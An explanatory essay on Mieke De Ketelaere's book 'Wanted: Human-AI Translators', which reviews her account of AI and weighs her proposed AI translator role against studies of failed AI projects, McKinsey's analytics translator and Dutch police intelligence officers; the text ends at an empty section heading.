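# Mieke De Ketelaere's "Wanted: Human-AI Translators" and the role of the AI translator

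## What is the book, and how was it received?

Geertrui Mieke De Ketelaere's *Wanted: Human-AI Translators* (2021) is an introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. The Belgian publisher Pelckmans published it in English with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence Demystified*. De Ketelaere explains how AI systems work and what they mean for jobs, privacy and society. She ties this explanation to one proposal, that AI needs what she calls AI translators. These are generalists who understand every part of an AI project well enough to talk with each specialist, and who pass on knowledge and concerns between engineers, managers, lawmakers and citizens. She offers the book as a manual for them.

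De Ketelaere is a Belgian engineer who first worked on AI in the early 1990s. Her Vlerick Business School staff profile, *Mieke De Ketelaere*, lists a master's degree in industrial engineering from Belgium and another in cybernetics and robotics from the University of Stuttgart. Training a small neural network there took three days, she recalls, long enough for her and her colleagues to go windsurfing on Lake Garda. She began a doctorate in Auckland, gave it up, and spent about 25 years in data and analytics at IBM, Microsoft, SAP and SAS. In *Eureka! with Mieke De Ketelaere* (2021), she told the analytics agency MultiMinds that at SAS she spent her days finding ways to "get into customers' heads" and gave evening talks urging the proper handling of personal data. In 2019 she moved to imec, a Belgian research institute for digital and nanotechnology, to direct its AI programme. She is now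 an adjunct professor at Vlerick.

### From plants to AI

The English text is a translation of the Dutch *Mens versus machine: Artificiële intelligentie ontrafeld* ("Human versus machine: artificial intelligence unravelled"), which De Ketelaere says on her website was launched in November 2020. Digital Wallonia's *Mieke De Ketelaere presents her new book 'Human versus Machine'* (2020) announces a webinar for 11 December, which is consistent with that date. The MultiMinds interview is harder to reconcile with it, because it is dated 10 March 2021 but the interviewer claims to have met her on publication day. The agency probably posted the interview some months late.

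A French edition, *Homme versus machine*, followed, and then the English one. Trade listings date the English edition to 2021, though it sometimes appears with the date 2022. The Dutch bookseller boekenlev.nl's *Wanted* (2021) gives April for the paperback, and Pelckmans' *Wanted* (2021) gives 10 June for the e-book. De Ketelaere also counts a German translation, though MultiMinds mentions only Dutch, French and English.

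De Ketelaere first wanted to write about plants and how they communicate through scent, according to a second-hand account in *Mens versus machine*, a 2022 podcast by VLAIO, the Flemish government's agency for innovation and enterprise. Celina Buyle, a business adviser at VLAIO, had heard the story on another podcast. In her account, a publisher told De Ketelaere that she was hardly known as a writer and had better start with AI, her own field. De Ketelaere took some time to consider this because there were already plenty of AI books, then noticed how hard it still was to explain AI to a mixed audience, since everyone meant something different by the word. The plants ended up in a small part near the end of the book.

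In the European Science-Media Hub's 2022 interview *Demystifying artificial intelligence*, De Ketelaere said that plants use the jasmine scent in her favourite perfume, Chanel No. 5, to warn each other of danger. She offered this as an example of intelligence in nature that people ignore while they dream of building it into machines.

De Ketelaere describes her motives more earnestly. On her website, she recalls that the writing turned into self-examination during the first lockdown of 2020, when she asked herself whether she had thought too much about the profit AI makes and too little about people and the planet. She told MultiMinds that her main reason was "complexity bias". The field had grown so fast, she said, that nobody had taken the time to explain it, so many people found AI too complex to deal with while others expected far too much of it.

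### How she built the book

According to De Ketelaere, an AI system needs three building blocks: algorithms (the mathematical formulae that let a computer learn), data for them to work on, and hardware with enough storage and speed. Each of the first three chapters covers one of these. The fourth covers automated decisions, and the fifth covers ethics, including how to become "responsible". The sixth, "From brain to plant", contains the conclusions. Each of the first five chapters ends with three interviews.

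The three technical chapters fill about 100 of the book's roughly 210 pages. That is a lot for an author who holds that the great challenge of AI is not technical, but it makes sense in a manual, because someone who has to explain an algorithm to a lawyer must know what the algorithm does.

Buyle's summary of the Dutch edition on the VLAIO podcast gives an idea of how technical the book is. In supervised learning, people label examples, such as which customers left a company and which stayed, and the algorithm looks for the pattern. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm groups similar cases without labels. Reinforcement learning works by reward and penalty, which Buyle compares to learning to walk through a doorway, where hitting the wall stops you and finding the opening lets you go on. De Ketelaere illustrates how bad data spoils a system with Amazon's experimental software for assessing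 job applicants. The software had learned from the CVs of earlier recruits, who were mostly men in jobs such as programming, and it gave women's CVs lower scores. She also asks whether an electric toothbrush from Colgate, with sensors that show where to brush more, really needs AI.

### What she counts as AI

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what intelligence is, so De Ketelaere uses a working definition of AI: "Computer systems that learn, make decisions and carry them out independently." This excludes ordinary software, which doesn't learn because a programmer writes out each step. It also excludes programs that only produce an analysis and don't carry out a decision.

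De Ketelaere explains machine learning through the history of AI. The first AI systems, after the term appeared in 1956, ran on rules of the form "if situation A occurs, take action B". Anyone could inspect these rules, but they took enormously long to write, and the system did nothing when no rule applied. For some tasks, such as her example of telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, nobody could write adequate rules. In machine learning, the computer finds patterns in data without a programmer defining the rules, so it can respond to new cases, but people find it harder to see why it made a particular decision. Neural networks are one kind of machine learning, loosely modelled on the layers of neurons in the brain, and deep learning uses networks with many layers.

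De Ketelaere's main example is a cucumber sorter built by Makoto Koike, a Japanese systems engineer from the car industry who began helping on his parents' farm in 2016. During the harvest, his mother spent at least eight hours a day sorting cucumbers into nine categories by shape, size and colour, a system the family thought too difficult to teach to part-time workers. Koike used free tools from Google to train a neural network on pictures of cucumbers until it could sort them the way she did. He then connected it to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer for hobby projects, and to a machine that moved each cucumber to the right category. The sorter meets every part of the definition because it learns from photographs, decides on a category and acts on the decision. De Ketelaere uses the example mainly to show how far AI has spread, since a non-expert could not have built the sorter alone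 a couple of decades earlier.

The definition is narrower than her own history of the field, because it excludes the rule-based programs with which AI began, which do not learn. It also does not clearly cover software that advises a doctor but leaves the decision to them. Buyle, paraphrasing the Dutch edition, describes systems that can *propose* decisions and also carry them out, which would include such software. This matters little in a popular book, but a translator who has to settle with a lawyer whether a product counts as AI would soon run into the problem.

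### Narrow, broad and super AI

De Ketelaere divides AI systems into three levels. Narrow AI does one or more specific tasks, often better than people, but is mostly useless for anything else. The cucumber sorter cannot filter spam, and it might not sort European cucumbers correctly because they look different from Japanese ones. Broad AI, which she also calls general AI, can transfer knowledge from one domain to another and work smoothly with people and other AI systems. Super AI would be "an order of magnitude more intelligent than humans".

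In 2021 De Ketelaere placed nearly all existing systems on the first level. She wrote that they processed information and found patterns but could not reason. A person who meets a lion on safari leaves, but stays put in front of a caged one at the zoo; an AI system might learn to recognise the lion very efficiently without grasping the difference. She gave the European Science-Media Hub a similar example in 2022. A vision system no longer recognises a picture of a snowman when it is turned upside down, whereas a child would. She judged broad AI to be "still a long way" off and super AI to be science fiction "for the time being", and left open whether any system would ever surpass human intelligence.

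Much of this is now out of date. In late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, interpret pictures, translate, discuss a legal text and prove mathematical theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, all without separate training for each task. Such models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks autonomously, alone or in teams with other models, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is very close to her description of broad AI, although she also wanted a broad system to combine information from different sensors and interact flexibly with its environment, which a text-only model does not do. The claim that AI cannot reason is the most outdated, since a current chatbot can easily handle her example of the lion in the zoo.

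Her three levels suggested slow progress from single-task systems like the cucumber sorter. Instead, developers trained very large networks on text, and one network turned out to work for thousands of tasks that nobody had specified beforehand. There were early signs of this when she wrote, since OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model of this kind, in 2020. Buyle mentioned it on the VLAIO podcast two years later but was still convinced that computers would not soon match people.

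On super AI, the book holds up better than the interviews because De Ketelaere hedged in the book. In November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, she told the European Science-Media Hub that stories of robots taking over the world were "so far away from reality". No system is far more intelligent than people at everything, but in parts of mathematics AI now finds results that the best human experts could not, and "science fiction" is no longer a good description of the progress that remains.

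When MultiMinds asked in 2021 whether people should fear AI, as Elon Musk did, De Ketelaere replied that it "is just a tool" and that "we can switch it off at any time". She had enjoyed a cartoon in which a man beats an AI at Go by switching it off. Her answer is true and sufficient for a cucumber sorter, but it applies less well to agents that work for hours without a person following each step. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong before switching the system off, and a company that runs half its business on it may be slow to do so. She partly recognized this in the same interview, when she advised companies to be vigilant from the start of development and to think ahead about how to correct course.

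De Ketelaere has since updated her account of AI. *(Gen)AI* (2026), her slides for a talk in April 2026, includes the launch of ChatGPT and the label "General Purpose" on her timeline of AI's booms and winters. In the book, she adds difficult jobs to the old list of dull, dirty and dangerous jobs for machines. For generative AI, which produces text and images, the slides add another D, "dear", under the heading of cost reduction.

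Her working definition describes systems that learn, decide and carry out their decisions independently. It has aged better than her levels, because such systems were unusual in 2021 and the agents of 2026 fit the wording well.

### Reception

The closest thing to a review is the VLAIO podcast, which is favourable. The host, Werner Vanhorebeek, a self-declared layman, found that the book's division into software, data, hardware and people helped him understand the subject better. Buyle called the book a very good introduction for people who know little about AI. She recommended it even to entrepreneurs who think they know the technology, because of what it says about context and pitfalls. She had trained algorithms for years without thinking much about the machines they ran on, and the hardware chapter made her think about their energy use. Neither speaker tested the book's argument, and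 Buyle was not a neutral judge, since she recognised her own training in the description of the AI translator.

Other signs of interest come from businesses and public bodies. In September 2021 the events company nexxworks, which had De Ketelaere as a speaker at one of its innovation bootcamps, gave away the book's opening chapter as a free promotional e-book, De Ketelaere's *A Manual for AI Translators* (2021). On 14 November 2022 she gave the keynote, "Demystifying AI: The good, the bad & the ugly", at a European Parliament workshop on how the public sees AI. She then joined a conversation with, among others, Eva Kaili, a vice-president of the Parliament, and Nathanael Ackerman of AI4Belgium, the network that had hosted her book webinar two years before. The programme, STOA's *Artificial intelligence public perspectives* (2022), lists her as a professor at Vlerick and does not mention the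 book, so the invitation is better evidence of her standing as a speaker than of the book's influence.

Searches found no critical or scholarly reviews in Dutch, French or English, and no sales figures. Boekenlev.nl shows no reader ratings for the English paperback. The library entries for the other two editions, the online Bibliotheek's *Mens versus machine* and *Homme versus machine*, contain only the publisher's description.

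The honours went to De Ketelaere rather than to the book. She was a nominee for Belgian ICT Woman of the Year in 2018, before the book existed, and Inspiring Fifty Belgium put her on its list of women in technology in 2020. Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, named her a "Digital Mind". Dwengo, an educational charity, dates this to 2020, and VLAIO dates it to 2021. She came second in the election of Belgium's ICT personality of the year in 2022 and 2023, and Vlerick Business School reports that she won the title of IT Person of 2024.

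## Why does De Ketelaere think AI needs translators?

De Ketelaere opens the book with three scenes from one weekday in 2019. In the morning, she and some colleagues from imec met the management of a Belgian energy supplier. For an hour they talked about automatic systems that would use customer data and smart meters to build a more personal relationship with customers. Then someone from the supplier said that "maybe we should do something about AI as well". The managers had not realised that the imec team had been describing AI without using the word.

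Later that day, a member of her team brought in the results of a new method that, in theory, made an AI system more accurate. The team was pleased, but De Ketelaere had doubts. She didn't know whether the companies that relied on imec's algorithms needed the improvement, whether it would be worth the extra cost, or how to explain it to anyone outside. She also wondered what would happen if the result ended up online, since the work of naive researchers had already become the basis for software that violated people's privacy.

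In the evening a relative phoned, frightened by a debate about AI. She asked whether robots would take over people's work, and who was responsible when self-driving cars caused accidents. De Ketelaere tried to answer every question, but the relative was still afraid when they finished.

De Ketelaere can now laugh about the misunderstanding with the energy supplier, but she treats it as a symptom of a "frightening reality" in which managers will be responsible for systems they cannot recognise. The misunderstanding also reflects badly on the specialists, who talked for an hour without using the one word their clients were waiting for. That supports her case for translation, but a habit of asking clients what they had understood might have been enough. The phone call fits her argument less well, because someone who could explain AI did so, and the explanation didn't help much.

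### The argument

De Ketelaere argues that managers have final responsibility for AI systems but do not understand how they work or what they imply. Engineers look at the same systems with "a very narrow, technical eye" and too often ignore the social consequences. In her view, AI projects most often fail in the step from technical work to real-world use. Much of the AI community still believes that technical rules are enough to prevent harm. She disagrees because engineers alone cannot foresee every situation their systems will meet.

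De Ketelaere concludes that as many disciplines as possible must join the debate. Lawyers, managers, citizens and engineers ask different questions about AI, so somebody has to explain each group's needs and concerns to the others. In her view, AI has too many specialists, who know a lot about one aspect, and too few generalists. She fears that without such people, nobody will address the contradictions in AI and the field will enter another period of disappointment and lost funding.

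The figure accompanying this argument shows the AI translator among six groups: sociologists, citizens, businesses, technologists, policymakers and governments. If every group had to talk directly to every other group, there would be fifteen separate conversations. With a translator between them there are six, though this makes the translator's role very demanding. Lawyers are prominent in the text but have no separate place in the figure.

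In her 2022 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, De Ketelaere explained how academics, businesses and governments came to talk about AI differently. In the early 1990s AI was only an academic discipline. A decade or so later businesses became interested and brought their own language, with phrases such as "data is the new oil". Governments joined around 2012 and talked about rules, laws and ethics. Now all three discuss AI together but no longer understand each other, which she called "a Babylonian confusion of tongues".

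This is one engineer's recollection, but it is plausible, and it explains why better technology would not clear up the confusion. It leaves out that companies and governments use different words partly because they want different things. A company that calls data the new oil wants to extract as much of it as possible, and a government that talks about rules may want to stop the company.

### What managers and engineers miss

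Some evidence supports her view of managers, but most of it comes from people's experience rather than from measurement. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for organisations that run AI systems, describes a gap between perceived and actual competence as a recurring root cause of failed projects. The gap matters most when an organisation without enough expertise moves AI from giving advice to running operations. *AI and Agile Software Development* (2025) summarises a workshop where one group of practitioners named "missing AI literacy" as the main reason why AI tools brought no value. They also gave it as the reason teams could not handle hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. These were software teams, so the lack of knowledge is not limited to managers.

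The scene at the energy supplier would be unlikely today. In *The GenAI Divide*, a study of generative AI in business, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) found that workers at over 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Managers can now recognize AI, but they may not understand the AI they are responsible for, and using a chatbot every day may even make them overconfident that they do.

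De Ketelaere includes herself in her criticism of engineers, writing that she often gets enthusiastic about a technology and only later sees its social side. In the European Science-Media Hub interview, she gave the example of Google's smart glasses, which she said people rejected because the designers had forgotten to include the community.

Chappidi and Singh (2026) provide better evidence in *To Build or Not to Build?*, which examines why organisations abandon AI systems. They analysed 91 cases from a public database of AI incidents and surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 17 further cases. Ethical concerns such as discrimination or privacy played a part in 81 of the public cases but in only 3 of the practitioners' cases. Part of this gap arises because the database collects harms and mostly covers systems already in use. Still, the gap is roughly what one would expect if organisations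 seldom considered social effects until a system was in use and somebody complained.

The same cases support her claim that technical rules are not enough. In about half of the public cases, pressure from affected users, civil rights groups, journalists and others outside the organisation contributed to the decision to give up the system. These people noticed or took seriously problems that the organisation had not resolved, which is a good reason to involve them earlier. This does not yet show that a generalist is needed between them and the organisation. A company could instead put a lawyer and a sociologist on the project team, or teach its engineers and managers more about each other's work.

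### Why AI projects fail

De Ketelaere's claim that AI projects most often fail in translation is about frequency, and she gives no figures for it in her opening argument. The best-known study came three years after the English edition. For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, from 2024, researchers at the American research organisation interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers. They found five root causes:

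- failures of leadership
- poor data
- technical staff chasing new technology for its own sake
- too little investment in the infrastructure for putting a system to use
- problems beyond what AI could do at the time

Two of these, leadership and chasing technology, fit her argument well. *More than 80% of AI Projects Fail, Rand Study Finds* (2024) quotes a RAND example in which leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price when they need the price with the best profit margin. The engineers then build a system that solves the wrong problem. RAND's first recommendation to industry is to make sure that technical staff also understand the purpose of a project and the setting in which people will use it.

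*Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) goes further and counts only the last of the five causes as technical. This classification favours De Ketelaere's view too much. Missing data and missing infrastructure may be organisational problems, but an organisation can fully understand them and still lack the money to fix them. RAND also interviewed the people who build AI, who are more likely to notice their managers' mistakes than their own.

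The RAND study's most quoted number is less reliable than its list of causes. RAND reported that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other IT projects. The blog post that quotes this also gives a rule of thumb that up to 70% of IT projects fail in some way. Both can't be right, since twice 70% is more than 100%, so people evidently mean different things by failure.

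The same problem affects the 95% failure rate that Challapally and colleagues made famous in July 2025. They reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. They found that 60% of organisations had investigated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully, so a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. They counted an implementation as successful if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and they describe their figures as only "directionally accurate".

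Challapally and colleagues mainly blamed tools that did not remember feedback, adapt to their users or fit the way people worked. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analysing contracts, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it. A translator might have saved the firm that money by asking her what she needed. The report also describes a problem of incentives. When executives divided an imaginary $100 among departments, at least half went to sales and marketing, where results are easy to measure, although back-office uses often brought better returns. A procurement executive at a pharmaceutical company understood that a tool would make the team faster but did not know how to justify it to the chief executive, because it would not directly raise revenue or cut measurable costs.

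Larger surveys have similarly mixed results. In an S&P Global survey of more than 1,000 people in North America and Europe, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier (CIO Dive, 2025). Respondents named cost, data privacy and security as the main obstacles. But according to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem*, S&P Global also found that organisations with above-average failure rates were more likely to report failures of communication and targeting than failures of the technology. Both findings can be true if every company struggles with costs but those with more failures also choose the wrong projects. Abandoning a weak idea after a cheap trial is also not necessarily a failure.

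The 2026 figures are also inconclusive. Kitson (2026), in *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*, reported a Gartner survey of 1,303 respondents, which found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or took an AI-first approach. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* for the technology site TechRadar, reported a finding that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects over unclear goals, which would support De Ketelaere's argument. But *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for judging AI in companies, cites a survey of 306 practitioners who run AI agents, and their main barrier was reliability. Most of them let an agent take only a few steps before a person intervenes. Unreliability is a technical problem that cannot be fixed by explaining it to managers.

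Of the 17 cases that Chappidi and Singh collected from practitioners, 12 were projects that the organisation had abandoned, and the paper lists the reasons for each. In eight of the 12, the practitioner said that nobody had scoped the project well or that it had no clear criterion of success. A good translator could plausibly have helped with those, but all eight also had other problems, such as too little data, a lack of computing power or a change of priorities. The remaining four failed for reasons such as unobtainable data or a cheaper product on the market. Twelve volunteered cases are far too few to generalise from, but they suggest that misunderstanding is common and rarely the only cause.

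Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes the most detailed study. Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues spent four years among the software developers of a multinational fashion company and compared one team's successful project with its failed one. The successful tool helped distribute products to shops. The roughly ten specialists who did this work had the same boss, and they gave the developers their time because the tool would help with their main task. The failed tool was meant to improve the ratio of sales to payroll costs in the shops. To build it, the developers needed the knowledge of nearly 200 store managers, who answered to different superiors, ran very different shops and saw the tool as peripheral to their job.

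The failure came partly from poor communication, and Karunakaran suggests that companies may want a go-between to pass information between developers and other staff. This is close to De Ketelaere's proposal. But the first recommendation is that managers give the developers a mandate, for example by requiring experts to answer their emails within a set time. The researchers also suggest a smaller project, perhaps for the 10 or 20 worst-performing shops. Without a mandate or a smaller project, a go-between would have spent a lot of time chasing store managers who had no reason to reply.

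One step in AI projects, turning a business goal into a machine learning task, does look like translation in De Ketelaere's sense. A company that wants to "reduce customer churn" has not yet said what its software should do. The software might predict which customers will leave, estimate when they will leave, or sort customers into groups, and each of these is a different machine learning task. Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues (2026), in *From Business Problems to AI Solutions*, reviewed 18 published methods for turning a business problem into a machine learning specification. Only four gave partial guidance on choosing the task, and none gave systematic guidance. They call this the "Analytics Translation Problem" and say that practitioners mostly rely on intuition. The review shows that the step is difficult and poorly supported, but it does not measure how many projects fail there.

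The evidence supports a weaker claim than De Ketelaere's. Misunderstandings about what a system is for contribute to many failures, usually together with bad data, cost, unreliable technology or poor incentives, but nobody has shown that they are the most frequent cause. She can make the stronger claim because she uses "translating" in two senses. If it covers everything between a working algorithm and a useful product, then most failures do happen there, almost by definition. General Motors, for instance, used AI to design a seat bracket that worked but never went into production. But the translator she wants explains things and passes on concerns, which can fix only some of these problems.

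### Conflicts that understanding does not remove

De Ketelaere mostly writes as if the groups would cooperate once they understood each other, but sometimes they understand each other well and still disagree. The energy supplier wants to know more about its customers, and explaining the system better could increase the conflict, because a customer who learns exactly what a smart meter reveals may want the company to know less.

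One of Chappidi and Singh's practitioners, who worked on a system for extracting details from leases, warned the client that the model might invent some details. The client "favored an AI-integrated solution first" and the project went ahead. The practitioner had warned the right person in plain terms but lacked the power to stop the project. By contrast, many of the systems in the public cases ended after outsiders put pressure on the organisation through public criticism, the press or the law.

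The best reply is that people cannot defend their interests in a system they don't understand. A customer who has never heard what a smart meter records will not object to it, and a store manager may not see that a tool for cutting payroll costs could lead the shop to lose some staff. A translator can also show which part of a dispute is a misunderstanding, so that the parties argue only about their actual disagreement. This help is useful but modest, because the parties still need a law, a negotiation or a decision from someone with authority to settle that disagreement.

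### Models that nobody can fully explain

A translator also needs an explanation to translate. De Ketelaere admits that machine learning is less transparent than written rules, and the large models that have appeared since are much harder to explain. Their developers can inspect every number inside a model but cannot fully explain how those numbers produce a particular answer. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team was moving its focus away from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months.

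If the engineers have no full explanation, a translator cannot give one to a judge or a worried relative. The translator may also offer a neat story when nobody knows the answer.

But most of the people in De Ketelaere's figure do not need a full account of how a system works. The energy supplier's managers needed to know that the conversation was about AI, what data the system would use, how often it would be wrong and who would check it. Engineers can answer such questions by testing a system, even when they cannot explain it, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The practitioners who stop their agents after a few steps are also managing without a full explanation.

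Partial explanations are also getting better. Lindsey says that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A human translator could pass on their output with that warning. This is less satisfactory for someone refused a loan by an AI system, because an error rate does not explain the refusal.

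## What does an AI translator do, and does the role work?

In De Ketelaere's book, the AI translator passes on needs and concerns, but should also judge whether an algorithm could do harm once it is online, explain systems to lawyers, and advise against AI where it doesn't help. This last task is probably the least comfortable, because a company that hires an AI translator has usually already decided that it wants AI.

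In *Future Says S3E2*, an interview for the engineering software company Altair, De Ketelaere put social skills first because they let a translator see when someone isn't following or when there is tension between teams. She called this "much more important to me than being a deep-dive expert". She said the translator should be a neutral person between the business and technical sides and should report directly to top management. Without such a person, she joked, businesspeople look at their phones as soon as they hear the word "technology".

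She also compared the translator to a general practitioner, whom patients see before they see a specialist. She said medicine has had 3,000 years to work out this arrangement, and computing only about 70. The comparison explains the breadth of the job well, but it overstates the translator's independence. A doctor has recognised training and a duty to the patient, whereas an AI translator is usually paid by the company that wants the system, not by the people whose concerns the translator is supposed to pass on.

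Her ranking of skills also fits some of the translator's tasks better than others. Social skill is enough to notice that a manager is confused. But judging whether an algorithm is harmful requires noticing when an engineer's reassuring answer is wrong, and social skill isn't enough for that.

### Questions about context

De Ketelaere gave MultiMinds a set of questions to ask before building anything. Does the system make decisions about an object or a person? Does it decide for an individual or a group? Is the effect immediate or long-term? The answers should help a company decide whether to automate the whole process or keep a person in it. The questions apply roughly as follows to three systems she mentioned.

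| System | What it sorts | Who feels the effect | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop recommender | Products | One customer | At once |
| News feed | News items | Each reader, and eventually society | Slowly |
| Job selection | People | Each applicant, and whole groups if the system is biased | At once |

She considers the recommender fairly harmless. The news feed may have little effect on any one reader but can polarise society over time. She therefore wants companies to warn users about it, as patients are warned about the long-term use of a medicine. She says "things get risky" with job selection, because of unconscious bias.

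The questions are most useful for the news feed, because a team that tests its software on individual users for a few weeks will not see effects that take years to develop and appear only in society as a whole. They are less reliable as a measure of danger, since none of them covers how bad a mistake would be or whether anyone could undo it. Software that inspects aircraft parts, for example, makes decisions about objects but can still do serious harm. De Ketelaere offered the questions as examples rather than a complete list, and a translator would be wise to add one about the consequences of mistakes.

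She also gave MultiMinds an example of context getting lost between departments. A data scientist trains a facial recognition model on people in Western countries, and the company then uses it in Asia, where it makes painful errors. She blamed human error, since nobody on the business side had told the data scientist where the company would use the model. A translator could prevent this by asking the business side.

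### Amazon's CV software

The Amazon software that marked down women's CVs is a harder test of the role. On the VLAIO podcast, Buyle said checking the data behind such a system is a job for the AI translator, who knows both how algorithms work and what the data mean to the business. According to Buyle, the book also recommends mixed teams, because someone trained in the humanities looks at a system's input and output differently from a programmer, who wants the highest predictive power.

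A translator on this project could start by asking the recruiters what they mean by a good applicant. If they point to past hires, the translator could then ask who is missing from that record. It shows how the people who got the job performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. If recruiters had overlooked good female applicants, the data would not show the mistake, and an algorithm could repeat it while scoring well in every test against the same data.

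The translator would ask the engineers whether men and women with similar qualifications receive similar scores. Deleting gender from the data would not be enough, because a women's college or a women's football team on a CV still reveals it. The translator would ask the lawyers what difference in scores would count as discrimination, and whether a recruiter who only approves the software's ranking counts as human oversight. Applicants could say whether they would know that software had read their CV and how they would challenge a low score.

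The best argument for having one person collect the answers is that they depend on each other. The engineers cannot choose a test until the lawyers have said what matters, and the lawyers cannot judge the recruiters' role until they know whether anyone reads the low-scoring CVs. A good employment lawyer or a careful data scientist could ask any of these questions, so the translator's advantage is being responsible for asking them.

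### The analytics translator

The idea of such a go-between is older than the book. Writing for the consultancy McKinsey, Henke, Levine and McInerney (2018) promoted "the new must-have role" in *Analytics translator*. Their translator helps managers choose the most valuable problems to solve, explains these goals to data scientists, helps find the right data, checks that the solution suits its users, turns the results into recommendations and finally "drives adoption".

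They consider domain knowledge (of the industry and the company) by far the most important skill, so they advise companies to train their own employees instead of hiring outsiders. Translators don't need to build models, but they should know which kinds exist and recognise errors such as overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. This is a more precise technical requirement than any De Ketelaere gave in her interviews.

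The two roles differ most in whom they serve. McKinsey's translator connects two groups inside a company, and success means a return on investment. De Ketelaere adds citizens, lawmakers and sociologists, and wants translators to connect profit with people and the planet. Her translator can also refuse a project. McKinsey's could reject one as unprofitable, but none of the role's five steps requires anyone to check whether a profitable system harms people outside the company. De Ketelaere's role is therefore more valuable to society, but a company would find it harder to justify financially.

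The history of the older role is not entirely encouraging. Henke and colleagues quoted an estimate that demand in the United States alone might reach two to four million translators by 2026. McKinsey had an interest in the idea because it was training translators itself. *The new analytics translator* describes its early goal of about 200 graduates and a later total of more than 1,500. Two years after the 2018 article, Data Science Central's *Analytics Translators* says that many data scientists had changed their LinkedIn titles to "analytics translator" although nobody knew what it meant. The role is so loosely defined that it is hard to say whether the forecast for 2026 came true.

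### Translators in the Dutch police

The best evidence on what such intermediaries do comes from *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), a study of Dutch police intelligence officers who had to explain a crime prediction system to police managers. The fieldwork ran from October 2016 to April 2019. One of the researchers spent 565 hours observing and joining in the work of an intelligence department of about 15 people in a large city, and conducted 33 interviews with the officers, data scientists, managers and police on patrol.

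The Crime Anticipation System divided the country into small squares and predicted where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were most likely. It used 47 variables, including the average house price and the time since the last burglary. Police data scientists built it and left out data on individuals to prevent profiling. After a trial in five cities, evaluators proposed that intelligence officers should add context to the predictions and find out their causes. The data scientists thought the officers could do this without understanding the technology, and one said the officers "just get the maps."

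At first the officers were messengers. Each week they clicked through 168 selections in a menu and copied every prediction into a long list. They assumed that the managers knew what was behind the predictions, but the managers didn't and found the lists too long to use.

The officers then tried to become interpreters. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square had turned red, but received a list of the variables that didn't show which ones mattered for a given prediction. They also found what looked like mistakes. When an officer reported that the system was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, a data scientist replied that the place was a parking area.

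The officers had more success with the managers, who wanted "as little as possible". They cut the predictions to five periods and two places, deleted any that made no sense to them, and added details such as outdated locks or the names of possible suspects. The managers liked this and gave them about 20 minutes at the start of regular meetings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year. The managers largely credited the algorithm, although the researchers point out that burglars may have moved on to other crimes.

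In the last stage, the officers stopped translating. They commissioned a simple Excel-based tool that showed past crime patterns, trusted it more than the prediction system, and based their advice on it. They presented this advice on a single slide without naming its source. The head of the department thought the officers should keep such choices away from the managers, who looked at their phones during explanations and mostly followed the recommendations. The managers never noticed that they were no longer getting the algorithm's predictions.

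Waardenburg and colleagues call this final role "curator" and attribute it to the opacity of machine learning. In their account, the officers replaced the predictions because they could not understand them. This is only part of the explanation, because the police could have removed at least some of the barrier to understanding. The system used logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A programmer can usually list the variables that contributed most to such a prediction, and one officer said that even the top three would help. The list would not have revealed the causes of a burglary, but it would have answered much of what the officers were asking. The officers also worked in a different building from the data scientists and had organised meetings with them only about twice a year.

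De Ketelaere could fairly reply that these officers were not translators in her sense. Their job had not required any knowledge of technology or police work, and nobody had trained them for the new task. But they had, or soon acquired, much of what she asks for. They learned to read the managers well, worked between the technical and operational sides, and had direct access to those in charge. This made them influential, even though they knew too little about the technology to represent the system faithfully. The case is a good reason not to rank social skill so far above technical knowledge.

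It also shows that neutrality depends little on character. The officers had no obvious wish to deceive anyone, and their own tool may have given better advice, though nobody tested this. They gradually aligned themselves with the group that listened to and rewarded them. They also undermined a safeguard by adding the names of suspects, because the developers had deliberately excluded information about individuals. One of the developers had himself encouraged them to add who might commit the crimes.

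The researchers recommend clear limits on the role, close monitoring, and cooperation between developers and users from the start. Translators could begin by marking which parts of their advice come from the system and which are their own, a small step that would have exposed the substitution in the first week.

These findings come from one department, although officers from other stations also spoke of the need to replace predictions when they met near the end of the fieldwork. In a later study of data professionals in the police, Fest and colleagues (2023) describe a broader shift of influence from officials who deal with citizens to the people who design, build and manage information systems. In the Dutch case, some of that influence went to the go-betweens instead. Neither study compares projects that had a translator with projects that did not, so they are better evidence of the role's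 risks than of its benefits.

### Training translators

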